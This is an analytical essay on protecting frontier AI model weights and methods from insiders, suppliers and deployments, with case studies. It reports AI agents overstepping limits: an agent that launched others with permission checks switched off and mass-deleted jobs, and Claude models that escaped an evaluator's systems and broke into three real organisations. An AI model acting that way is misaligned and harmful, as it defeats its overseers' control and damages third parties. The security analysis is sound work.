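The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on AI to his personal Google cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The FBI arrested him in March 2024.

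In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out part of the verdict in August. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that he acquitted Ding of espionage. The theft conviction stands. The judge called the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found too little evidence that Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government still imposed sanctions on his company and four investment entities in October.

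Ding's case fits poorly with the idea that short tenure is to blame. According to the indictment, Google hired him in 2019, about three years before the uploads began. Google was also far richer than any AI start-up and had a large security staff, yet Ding copied files for almost a year using methods the judge considered feeble, and a more skilled thief might have been more successful.

Nobody vets a founder at the point of hiring, and a security team may struggle to investigate its own boss. Security teams have no veto over what executives do, according to a recruiter of security staff quoted by Huxiu.

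Two AI cases, one of them unproven, are not enough evidence to tell whether new staff are riskier than long-serving staff. They do suggest that employers should not rely on checks at hiring, since neither man seems to have had a history that an ordinary check would have flagged.

### Hiring people to watch the staff

Developers have responded by hiring people to catch insiders. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, counted these counterintelligence hires, and Reuters published the figures, which Ma repeats.

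| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |

Most of the salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000. Job advertisements give some idea of the experience required and the work involved. OpenAI wants a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, at a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000, according to Huxiu. In early 2024 it asked for three years' experience and offered $140,000 to $275,000. Anthropic's internal risk investigators follow up technical alerts, assess outside threats to employees and conduct sensitive interviews. They use tools that collect security logs, look for confidential data leaving the company and flag abnormal behaviour.

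OpenAI has also moved existing staff. In August 2026, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. This reassignment likely involves far more people than the counterintelligence team does.

Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring has roughly kept pace with its workforce. Its nine hires in 2024 amounted to one for every 104 employees at the end of that year. By autumn 2026 it had made 56 since the start of 2024, or one for every 95 employees. These counts leave out anyone hired before 2024 and don't show who has since left. OpenAI's 31 hires over two years amount to one for every 145 employees at its March headcount, or one for every 258 if it reaches 8,000 employees.

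Keeping pace in this sense probably only stops p, each person's chance of getting away with a theft, from rising. If Anthropic's access pool had grown as fast as its workforce since 2024 and p had stayed the same, the total insider risk would have risen more than fivefold, provided that total was small to begin with. To offset that growth, the new investigators would have to cut p to less than a fifth of its earlier value. They may have done so, but hiring figures don't measure that.

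Watching the staff also has drawbacks besides the salaries it requires. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on October 1, 2026, after a leak investigation in which its security team examined their personal phones, according to Huxiu. OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information. They denied leaking, and wrote in an open letter that such sudden dismissals were destroying the open culture the company had once valued. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who resent investigators are less likely to report suspicions to them, and that resentment could raise p for many people at once.

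### Whether only large developers can afford it

Large developers benefit from economies of scale when paying for counterintelligence staff. Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. If all 56 of its counterintelligence hires earned $500,000 a year, they would cost $28 million annually, less than half a percent of its annualized personnel spending. A sixty-person developer that hired four counterintelligence investigators at $300,000 each would spend $1.2 million a year and have one investigator for every fifteen employees.

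It might not find four. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent" and that demand exceeded supply (Ma). Hiring by large developers therefore makes security staff more expensive for everyone else.

Much of the work doesn't need a permanent team, though. A developer that hires ten people a year can pay an outside firm to check them, and the price per person needn't be much higher than Anthropic's. The founders can speak to every referee themselves. If the developer has sixty staff, about 17% of them have been there less than a year, and everyone probably knows everyone else. That familiarity can be misleading, since friends and relatives recruited some of the spies Herbig studied, but it provides information that a company of 5,300 has to pay investigators to collect. A small developer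 can't easily buy round-the-clock monitoring or hire someone who has handled a real espionage case.

A small developer's advantage in vetting also depends on staying small. Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023, and by the time it reached 300, at least 72% of its staff had joined that year. OpenAI was more than twice as large and had a smaller share of new hires. On these figures, rapid growth strains vetting more than size does, and a new developer trying to catch the leaders will usually have to grow quickly.

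A large developer can also choose whom to trust from a longer list. At most 940 of Anthropic's employees in September 2026 had been there since the end of 2024, but 940 would still be more than twenty candidates for each place in an access pool of 40. A sixty-person laboratory that had doubled in the past year would have at most thirty people with a year's service, too few to fill the same pool. If developers gave access to the weights only to people they had observed for a year or two, most recent hires would add little to the risk of weight theft.

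Some of the newest employees are engineers hired to train a developer's models and make them run faster, so keeping them away from the weights would slow that work. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that the leaders of AI companies would accept the delay. In a post quoted by AsiaOne, he wrote that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security" with competition so tense.

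## Can a large developer confine access to a few people?

The main reply to the headcount argument is that a developer can keep the number of people with access to the weights small, for example 40 out of 5,000, while its workforce grows. Whether it can do so depends on how many people need the weights to do their jobs and how much delay the company will tolerate.

### How to shrink the access pool

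Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost no use of a model, even by researchers at AI companies, requires direct access to its weights.

A developer can start by reducing the number of copies of its model weights. RAND recommends keeping them on a few monitored systems, since each forgotten copy on an old server is accessible to its own set of people. The developer can then grant access by role.

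| Kind of work | What it needs | Does it expose the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model to write, code or analyse | Text in, text out | No |
| Most safety and capability tests | The same, sometimes with safeguards off | No |
| Fine-tuning (further training on new data) | Permission to start a training job | Not if the new weights stay on the server |
| Studying how the model works inside | Its internal signals, sometimes the weights | Partly |
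| Speeding up the model or repairing the cluster | The machines that hold the weights | Often |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends separately counting the people who can run a model, those who can fine-tune it and those who can access its weights. The last count should include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still highly capable, which a company could easily forget to guard.

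For the work in the first three rows, the developer can build a copy-resistant interface, which RAND lists among its measures for SL3. The interface accepts only a short list of commands, such as answering a prompt or starting a training job, and none of them returns the weights. A few people will need more access than this, and the developer can require two-person control for them. If each person's yearly chance of turning against the developer, p, is 0.1% and independent of the others', two-person control cuts the yearly risk from a pool of 40 people from about 4% to less than 0.1%.

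The size of the weights also helps. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes. If the machines that hold it can send out at most one megabyte a second, copying it takes about 23 days, which gives the security team some time to notice.

A limit on outgoing data is harder to set for a developer with many customers. Suppose the customers receive a trillion tokens a day. At about four bytes a token, that is four terabytes of text, twice the size of the weights, so a thief could hide a copy of the weights in it. But if 1,000 groups of machines share the work equally and each can send only its share, four gigabytes a day, stealing the weights through one group would take 500 days. Heavy traffic is manageable as long as the developer caps each group separately and notices when several behave abnormally at once.

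A large developer can even find it easier to limit access to a small share of its staff. Somebody has to be able to repair the system at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes about five people once holidays are included, and two-person control raises that to ten. Ten people are a sixth of a sixty-person laboratory but 0.2% of a company of 5,000. The larger company has more clusters and more models in development, so it would need more than ten people, but probably not the 800 or so who would make up a sixth of its staff. Both developers could manage with fewer if engineers are willing to be on call at night.

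### What developers promise about insiders

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its February 2026 risk report lists ten controls on weights. A second employee must approve requests for access, the network limits outgoing data, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system also rejects sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, even if a thief has valid credentials. The August report again lists ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis on a security blog.

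Anthropic does not claim that these protections could stop sophisticated insiders, whom it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition covers roughly the access pool, regardless of skill. Anthropic is trying to keep everyone else out, though two-person approval also makes theft harder for the people it lets in.

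The exclusion was narrower until May 14, 2025, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders." Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under this security standard. The change matters for the headcount argument because restricting access to a few people is most reassuring if the developer can also stop thieves among them.

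Staff at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models may fall under the exclusion too, but the online forum essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that "insiders" should mean only people who work at Anthropic.

Anthropic has since tried to give fewer people access to its model weights. In 2024 it described non-binding plans to end permanent privileged access to the weights, give researchers tools that don't touch them directly, and plant fake weights to catch intruders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that fewer human and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now also block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how much it reduced access.

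Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that by the time AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, developers across the industry should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the most access could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. Controls would have to bind the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. Anthropic won't commit to this on its own, because it fears that developers with weaker protections would then set the pace of AI development.

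The other two leading developers' published commitments are vaguer on this point. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, OpenAI wants safeguards that can withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The passage the paper cites from Google DeepMind's safety framework is about AI models, rather than people, that might undermine human control when the company uses them internally. Neither statement limits how many people may have access to the weights.

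Some companies also separate their staff physically. According to Constantin, OpenAI's offices have "tented spaces", turnstiles, and different access rules for public and private meeting rooms. Meta goes further, with a restricted building for its Superintelligence Lab. These barriers stop colleagues outside from overhearing conversations and reading screens, but they do little against someone who is allowed inside. They also do little to protect weights, which are usually in data centres far from the office.

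### The people who run the machines

Somebody has to administer these restrictions. An engineer who maintains a cluster can often read a machine's memory, where the weights usually sit unencrypted while the model runs. Whoever manages permissions can give someone access, and whoever manages the logs may be able to delete evidence of access. An engineer can also change the software that enforces two-person control. A developer that counts only the people with permission to read the weights will miss those who could give themselves permission.

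Edward Snowden was a systems administrator working for a contractor when he took the NSA's files. After his disclosures in 2013, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it would cut its roughly 1,000 administrators by about 90% and introduce a two-person rule. The NSA had decades of experience in compartmentalizing secrets, but it had still let the number of technicians working around those secrets grow large.

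A developer can reduce the power of people with access by requiring a second engineer to review every change to the code, and by giving control of the logs to a separate team. Hardware for confidential computing may eventually help by keeping data encrypted in a machine's memory, so that even its administrators can't read it. In 2025, Brundage reported that the available versions could not handle full-size models and that nobody had tested them enough against serious attackers.

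AI agents add to the problem because they can act with the permissions of the person who starts them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started others with their permission checks switched off, and Anthropic found out because one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't check because it wasn't logging the employee's AI use. This was an accident, not a theft of weights. Still, a pool of 40 people may include thousands of agents, and removing people won't necessarily reduce that number.

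Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees and other AI systems. A large developer could spread the cost of such a system over many staff, but someone would also have to administer it.

### What research loses

Restricting access slows people down. Brundage notes that if fewer employees can reach the weights, some will find it harder to contribute, and if a company compartmentalises what it knows about its models, fewer people will be looking at each problem. He thinks a company could accept most individual measures, but not one that slowed research by, say, 50%, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a competitor.

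Even short approval delays add up. Suppose an experiment takes one day and its approval takes another half a day. A researcher who needs each result before designing the next experiment will complete about 167 in a year of 250 working days, compared with 250 if no approval were needed.

Strict security would block some experiments altogether. People who study a model's internal workings may need to export large amounts of its internal data, and strict controls would block this in case the data revealed the weights. Safety research would probably suffer more than most, because much of it consists of unusual tests on the newest and most capable model, which is the one a company most wants to restrict. Researchers might also lose the use of that model as an assistant, a loss that matters more as models improve.

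There is some evidence that tightening security disrupts a developer's other work. In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. It moved about 150 product engineers, equal to roughly 3% of its September workforce, to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training for a time, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

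Nobody has published a good estimate of how much productivity a developer loses by working under these controls permanently, once they are in place. Anthropic has run workloads in prototype environments with extreme security practices to measure this loss, but it did not report results in its October update. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

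Much of the burden of restricting access to model weights falls on the people who build and study models. The restriction would hardly affect the sales staff and most product teams at a company of thousands, but it would hinder nearly everyone at a small laboratory where almost all the staff train models or keep the cluster running.

### Confining know-how

Interfaces and limits on outgoing data don't stop people from passing on what they remember. RAND's report on algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model, lists 44 ways to steal them. These insights are valuable because, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of improvements could get the same result with about a third of the computing power.

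The experts RAND consulted rated spying through personal contact and exploiting weaknesses in staffing and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. Employees also leak information by accident, for example in conference talks.

RAND therefore makes compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting methods, so that fewer people and devices hold complete knowledge of them. The third of its five levels for insights involves formally classifying information, separating networks and running an insider-threat programme. The top two levels call for isolated rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights, because the restrictions have to cover much more of the working day.

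Headcount therefore still matters for methods. If 1,000 researchers know an important technique and 10% of them leave in a year, 100 people take that knowledge with them, even without any spying. If only 50 know it, the number falls to five, but the other 950 can't use or improve it.

Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much, and would focus on protecting weights instead. RAND accepts that a developer might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only SL2 for its methods, if it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. This is a sensible choice for many developers, but it greatly weakens the argument that a large developer can make up for its headcount by restricting access to its methods.

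### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best historical test of whether a huge organisation can confine a secret. It employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, most of them building or operating plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what their own job required. Many operators at Oak Ridge adjusted dials for months without knowing that their machines were separating uranium, and found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

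Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was much smaller and more open than the large, divided project it belonged to. It had a few thousand staff by 1945, and its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists there talk freely to one another. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium because he thought open discussion would solve problems faster.

The best-known spies worked in the open part of the project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, began passing secrets to the Soviet Union in 1941, before he came to the United States with the British team. He worked on the theory of implosion, which uses explosives to compress plutonium, and in June 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a physicist who joined at 18, offered to spy for the Soviet Union while on leave in New York in 1944.

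David Greenglass had much less access. He was an army machinist who helped make moulds for the explosives. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, who, by Greenglass's account, told him that he was working on an atomic bomb. His sketches were crude, but Soviet scientists could compare them with what Fuchs and Hall had supplied. The Soviet Union gained from all three men even though they did not work together or need to trust each other.

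Compartments also failed against someone whose job crossed them. George Koval, a Soviet agent serving in the US Army, measured radiation at Oak Ridge. The job took him into many parts of the site, while most workers saw only the part where they worked. An engineer who maintains every cluster at an AI company has similarly broad access.

Los Alamos also gives a rough value for p when a capable state badly wants the secret. Historians identified a fourth spy there, Oscar Seborer, in 2019. If the laboratory's staff had worked about 3,000 person-years by the end of the war, four spies make a yearly rate of about 0.13%. Even with twice as many person-years, the rate would be more than a thousand times that of known spies among Americans with clearances. Los Alamos was unusual, since the Soviet Union was a wartime ally with many young admirers, and historians have searched the laboratory's records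 very thoroughly. But it suggests that a yearly rate of 0.1% is not absurd for the staff of a top target.

Secrecy also caused problems at Oak Ridge. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later described how a colleague visited the plant and found workers storing uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Nobody had warned them, because they weren't supposed to know what the material was for. Los Alamos had to send Feynman to explain the danger.

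The Manhattan Project mostly supports the reply to the headcount argument. More than 100,000 people built or worked at plants such as Oak Ridge, but the bomb's design leaked mainly from Los Alamos, a laboratory with a few thousand people. Restricting access further within Los Alamos might have excluded Greenglass and perhaps Hall, but probably not Fuchs, who was doing the work that the secrecy was meant to protect. A small AI developer is somewhat like Los Alamos without Oak Ridge. It has far fewer employees than a large developer, but a careful large developer would keep most of its additional employees away from the weights.

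## How do internal software, suppliers and partners add ways in?

A large developer runs more software than a small one and works with more outside firms, which gives a thief more possible ways in. Even if most employees can't access the weights, someone could still break in through the payroll software or use a contractor's login. How much the extra ways in help a thief depends on how hard each one is to use and what it gives access to.

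### Measuring an attack surface

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed a way to score a single program. They list three kinds of things an attacker can use: entry and exit points (pieces of code that take in data or send it out), channels such as network connections, and stored data, such as files, that both the program and the attacker can read or change. Each item's score is the damage it would allow divided by the effort needed to gain access to it. Adding the scores within each kind gives three totals.

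One example compares two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. Code that runs with full control of the machine scores 5 for damage, and code with an ordinary user's powers scores 3. The effort score is 1 if anyone can reach the code and 3 if the attacker has to log in first. Courier's entry and exit points score as follows.

| Powers and access | Number | Damage ÷ effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control, no login | 56 | 5 ÷ 1 | 280 |
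| Full control, login needed | 31 | 5 ÷ 3 | 52 |
| Ordinary powers, login needed | 142 | 3 ÷ 3 | 142 |

These add up to 474. The paper gives 522, which doesn't match its own counts, but either total is worse than Cyrus's 384. About a quarter of Courier's entry and exit points have full control and require no login, and they account for 59% of its score. Cyrus does worse on channels because it opens one more network connection.

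The damage and effort scores are partly guesswork. Manadhata and colleagues also compared two file-transfer programs with 107 and 109 entry and exit points, and the ranking flipped when they changed how much extra damage they assigned to higher privileges. Courier, which had far more entry and exit points than Cyrus, scored worse under almost any choice. A large gap in the number of entry and exit points is therefore useful evidence even if people disagree about the scoring, but a small gap isn't.

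With a larger attack surface, an attacker can probably exploit a program's existing flaws with less effort and do more harm, but the program doesn't necessarily have more flaws. Mobility Engineering's *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* describes a formal result that, for the same attacker, a larger surface allows more potential attacks.

Manadhata and colleagues designed the method to compare similar programs, not whole companies, but the same reasoning is useful for a developer. Suppose a developer has 200 office tools, each scoring 1 for damage and 4 for effort. Dividing damage by effort gives 0.25 per tool, or 50 in total. A forgotten administrator account that gives anyone full control scores 5, as much as 20 of the tools. If the developer doubled its tools to 400 but closed ten such accounts, it would be no worse off by this measure.

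### Why systems and connections accumulate

Each new product needs software for billing, customer support and spotting abuse. New teams bring tools they used elsewhere, and engineers write small programs to save themselves time, which they can do much faster with AI. People have less incentive to remove an old tool than to add a new one. The person who wrote it may have left, another system may depend on it, and whoever switches it off will be blamed if something breaks.

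The number of connections between systems can grow faster than the number of systems. If every system connects to every other, n systems have n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 45 for ten systems and 4,950 for a hundred. Real companies don't connect everything, and if each system connects to five others, the number of connections grows in proportion to the number of systems, from 25 for ten systems to 250 for a hundred.

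An intruder can follow these connections from one system to another. Suppose every system connects to every other, and an intruder can exploit any one connection with a probability of 2%. In a network of 20 systems, each has about 0.4 exploitable connections on average, and a break-in usually goes no further than the system where it began. In a network of 100, each has about two, and a break-in at a random system has roughly an 80% chance of spreading to about 80% of the network. Break-ins can start to spread widely once there is around one exploitable connection per system, and a growing company could pass that point without noticing.

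This is one of the few ways in which size could make a developer disproportionately harder to secure. But a developer can avoid it by dividing the 100 systems into five separate groups of 20. It can also manage all logins through one central system, which needs far fewer connections, but anyone who breaks into that system can then get into all the others.

### Microsoft's old key

Microsoft's email breach of 2023 is the best-documented example of these problems at a very large firm. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, describes how hackers linked to China obtained a signing key that let them forge proof that they had logged in. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the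 State Department alone.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. The consumer login system was more than 20 years old, and staff still replaced its keys by hand. They stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its newer business system but not yet in the consumer one, and it had no automatic alerts about the age of active keys.

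A consumer key should not have opened business email. But customers had asked for a single service listing the valid keys for both systems, and Microsoft provided it without properly updating the software that told the two kinds of key apart. So the hackers could use an old consumer key to get into government mailboxes.

Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key and still didn't know when the Board reported. It suspects a link to an earlier intrusion by the same group in 2021, though it has no direct evidence. That intrusion came through Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft had bought in 2020. Microsoft believes the hackers had compromised an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. It then gave the engineer credentials for its corporate network, which let the hackers in too.

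A young company with one product is unlikely to have a forgotten key, a 20-year-old login system and a newly acquired subsidiary. But the Board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, and blamed a corporate culture that gave security too low a priority. Microsoft had more to secure because of its size and age, but it could have avoided neglecting it.

### Incidents at AI companies

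Reported incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly involved business data, internal discussions or unauthorised use of a model. None of the incidents below is known to have exposed model weights.

| Date | Company | Route | What outsiders reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Break-in to a staff forum | Details of AI designs |
| November 2025 | OpenAI | Phishing of an analytics supplier | Users' names, email addresses and other account details |
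| March 2026 | Anthropic | Misconfigured system for publishing web content | Information about the unreleased model Mythos Preview |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | Accidental exposure | Source code of Claude Code, its coding tool |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | A contractor's access | Use of Mythos Preview |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Suppliers' business software | Pay, job offers, meeting transcripts and staff messages |

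In the forum case, the hacker copied details from employees' posts but did not reach the systems where OpenAI stored and trained its models, according to Huxiu. That April, OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the police, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and probably had no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, later warned the board in a memo that the company was doing far too little to stop foreign powers from stealing its secrets. OpenAI had only a few hundred employees at the time of the hack, so this problem isn't limited to developers with thousands of staff.

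OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, to study how people used the website for its developer services. Hackers got into Mixpanel with a phishing text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel discovered the attack on November 9 but didn't share the affected data with OpenAI until November 25. The attacker got names and email addresses, which are useful for further phishing, but no passwords, payment details or chats. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and promised stricter requirements for all its suppliers, which may prevent future breaches.

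Data-labelling firms can have more sensitive information. Their workers write and grade answers used in training, so they may learn what a developer is trying to improve. Some also try out models before release. They need a model's answers rather than its weights, but every extra firm brings in workers the developer did not hire.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on security at AI companies, reports that a contractor's access let unauthorised users reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. The Slop, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of an online chat group guessed the model's web address from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. Anthropic said it had no evidence that anyone had compromised its own systems. Unauthorised use of a model is much less serious than possession of a copy, because the developer can cut off access.

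The October case was a test by Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency. Its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into software Anthropic had written itself, failed, and then turned to outside products, as reported in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post story.

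Anthropic says the agents reached neither source code nor weights, and that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and breaking the rules of the testing programme. Cathedral sells AI security tools, so it benefits from alarming results. But Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Post, thought they were significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Some of the messages the agents reached were about Anthropic's most advanced models, and a rival might find them useful even without the weights.

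### Software that runs next to the weights

Most of these suppliers' products had no obvious reason to connect to the machines that hold weights, but the software used to train and run models does have a reason to. Developers assemble this software from thousands of packages that other people wrote, using build systems that download and combine them. A malicious package may run with all the permissions of the machine that installs it.

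In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, the most widely used software for training AI models. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux by the usual method could get this package instead of the real component. It copied files from their machines, including login keys. The danger was the same for students and frontier developers.

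A large developer has more software packages to check and more machines that install them, but it can also afford to keep its own approved copies and have engineers inspect each change. A small developer that trains models with the same public software needs many of the same packages, so it doesn't have proportionally fewer dependencies just because it has fewer staff.

AI agents that hold internal credentials add further ways in, because an attacker who manipulates an agent may gain its access. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked better systems for controlling agents' permissions third in importance.

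### Evaluators with staff-like access

Outside evaluators can become insiders too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope.

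Six evaluators add about 0.1% to Anthropic's workforce. If all six could reach the weights, they would add 15% to a group of 40 people with access, but most evaluations don't need access to the weights. Evaluators are more likely to need unreleased models, internal documents and frank conversations with staff, all of which can reveal the developer's methods.

An evaluator that works with several developers is also an attractive target for spies. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so someone who compromised it might learn about two leading developers. METR is much smaller than either and presumably has less to spend on security. The developers can reduce this risk by requiring evaluators to work on company laptops and monitoring them as they would staff.

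Outside testing can also cause security failures when no spy is involved. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes three incidents, the earliest in April 2026, in which Claude models reached the internet from the systems of Irregular, an outside evaluator, and then broke into the systems of three real organisations. These were failures to contain the models, not thefts of weights, but they happened on a partner's systems, which Anthropic did not run. Irregular's services include testing and auditing for frontier laboratories and governments, according to the disclosures in *AI Security Priorities*.

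Keeping independent evaluators out for the sake of secrecy would remove a check on the developer. But the security risk of letting them in may be harder for a small developer to manage. Six evaluators at a sixty-person laboratory, for example, would increase the number of people with inside access by 10%.

### Can large developers replace their suppliers?

A large developer can write its own tools, while a small one has to buy almost everything. If Anthropic's account of the Cathedral test is right, the company's own software was harder to break than its suppliers' software. A developer can also buy a supplier, but then it takes over that company's laptops and old accounts, as Microsoft did when it bought Affirmed.

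Even when they buy from outside, large firms can spread the cost of checking suppliers over more employees. Suppose a laboratory with 60 employees uses 40 outside products, a company with 5,300 employees uses 400, and checking each product costs $20,000 a year. The laboratory pays $800,000, or about $13,300 per employee. The company pays $8 million, but only about $1,500 per employee.

A thief can still try all 400 products. If each product independently has a 0.5% chance per year of giving someone a way into the company, the yearly risk is 18% for the laboratory and 87% for the larger company. To match the laboratory's risk, the larger company would have to cut the chance for each product to about 0.05%, and it has ten times the budget to do so. Alternatively, it could accept that people will sometimes get into its office systems and make sure those systems don't lead to the weights. Anthropic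 says that separation held in October.

Large organisations also have more people to watch for intruders. The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the 2023 email breach. It had paid for more detailed logs, and its security staff had used three years' experience of suspicious mailbox activity to write their own alerts. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that smaller organisations would find such detailed analysis difficult. But Microsoft missed the intrusion despite having far more resources than the State Department's security team, so greater resources don't guarantee good monitoring.

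A developer that writes its own tools also has more code to maintain and more chances to make mistakes. Microsoft itself had built the login system that failed. People could see Claude Code's source code without breaking into a supplier.

A sixty-person laboratory with no customers would probably have avoided several of these incidents, because it would have had no customer accounts for Mixpanel to lose, no coding product whose source code it could expose, and no limited release for contractors to help with. But a laboratory of the same size that sold access to its model might well have used an analytics supplier and contractors. In these cases, having customers seems to matter more than having thousands of employees.

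Staying small would have helped less with the others. The laboratory's researchers would still need somewhere to discuss their work, and the laboratory could misconfigure its website as easily as Anthropic did. It would probably buy the same kinds of personnel and office software that Cathedral's agents exploited, and it might not have noticed the agents as quickly.

A new laboratory would not have had a signing key from 2016, but it might have used Microsoft's business email, where the stolen key could open essentially any account. The hackers read email from organisations including three think tanks.

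## What exposure do cloud, government and sovereign deployments add?

A model's weights must be in the memory of the machines that run it. When people use Claude or ChatGPT through an interface that the developer runs, they send text to those machines and get text back, but the weights never leave, as the essay *classified frontier* (2026) explains. Serving a million more customers this way may require more machines, but not a new host. A customer who wants the model on a closed network, or on hardware in its own building, needs a copy of the weights there, and the people who run that site may join the people with access to the weights.

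In 2023, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time protecting "that one file", which contains a model's weights. By late 2026, copies of the leading models were running on machines owned by cloud companies, governments and customers, and the developer's staff couldn't log in to some of those machines.

### Who runs the machines and who holds the keys

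| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | Who controls access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer, often in rented data centres | The developer |
| Resale through a cloud | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company, through automated systems |
| The Pentagon's classified cloud (OpenAI) | Presumably a cloud company, with OpenAI running the safety software | Unclear |
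| Los Alamos (OpenAI) | The laboratory | Presumably the laboratory |
| Hardware on a customer's premises (Gemini) | Google, a reseller or the customer | Google, if the hardware's protections hold |
| Stargate UAE (OpenAI, under construction) | OpenAI and Oracle, on a site that the Emirati firm G42 is building | Unclear |

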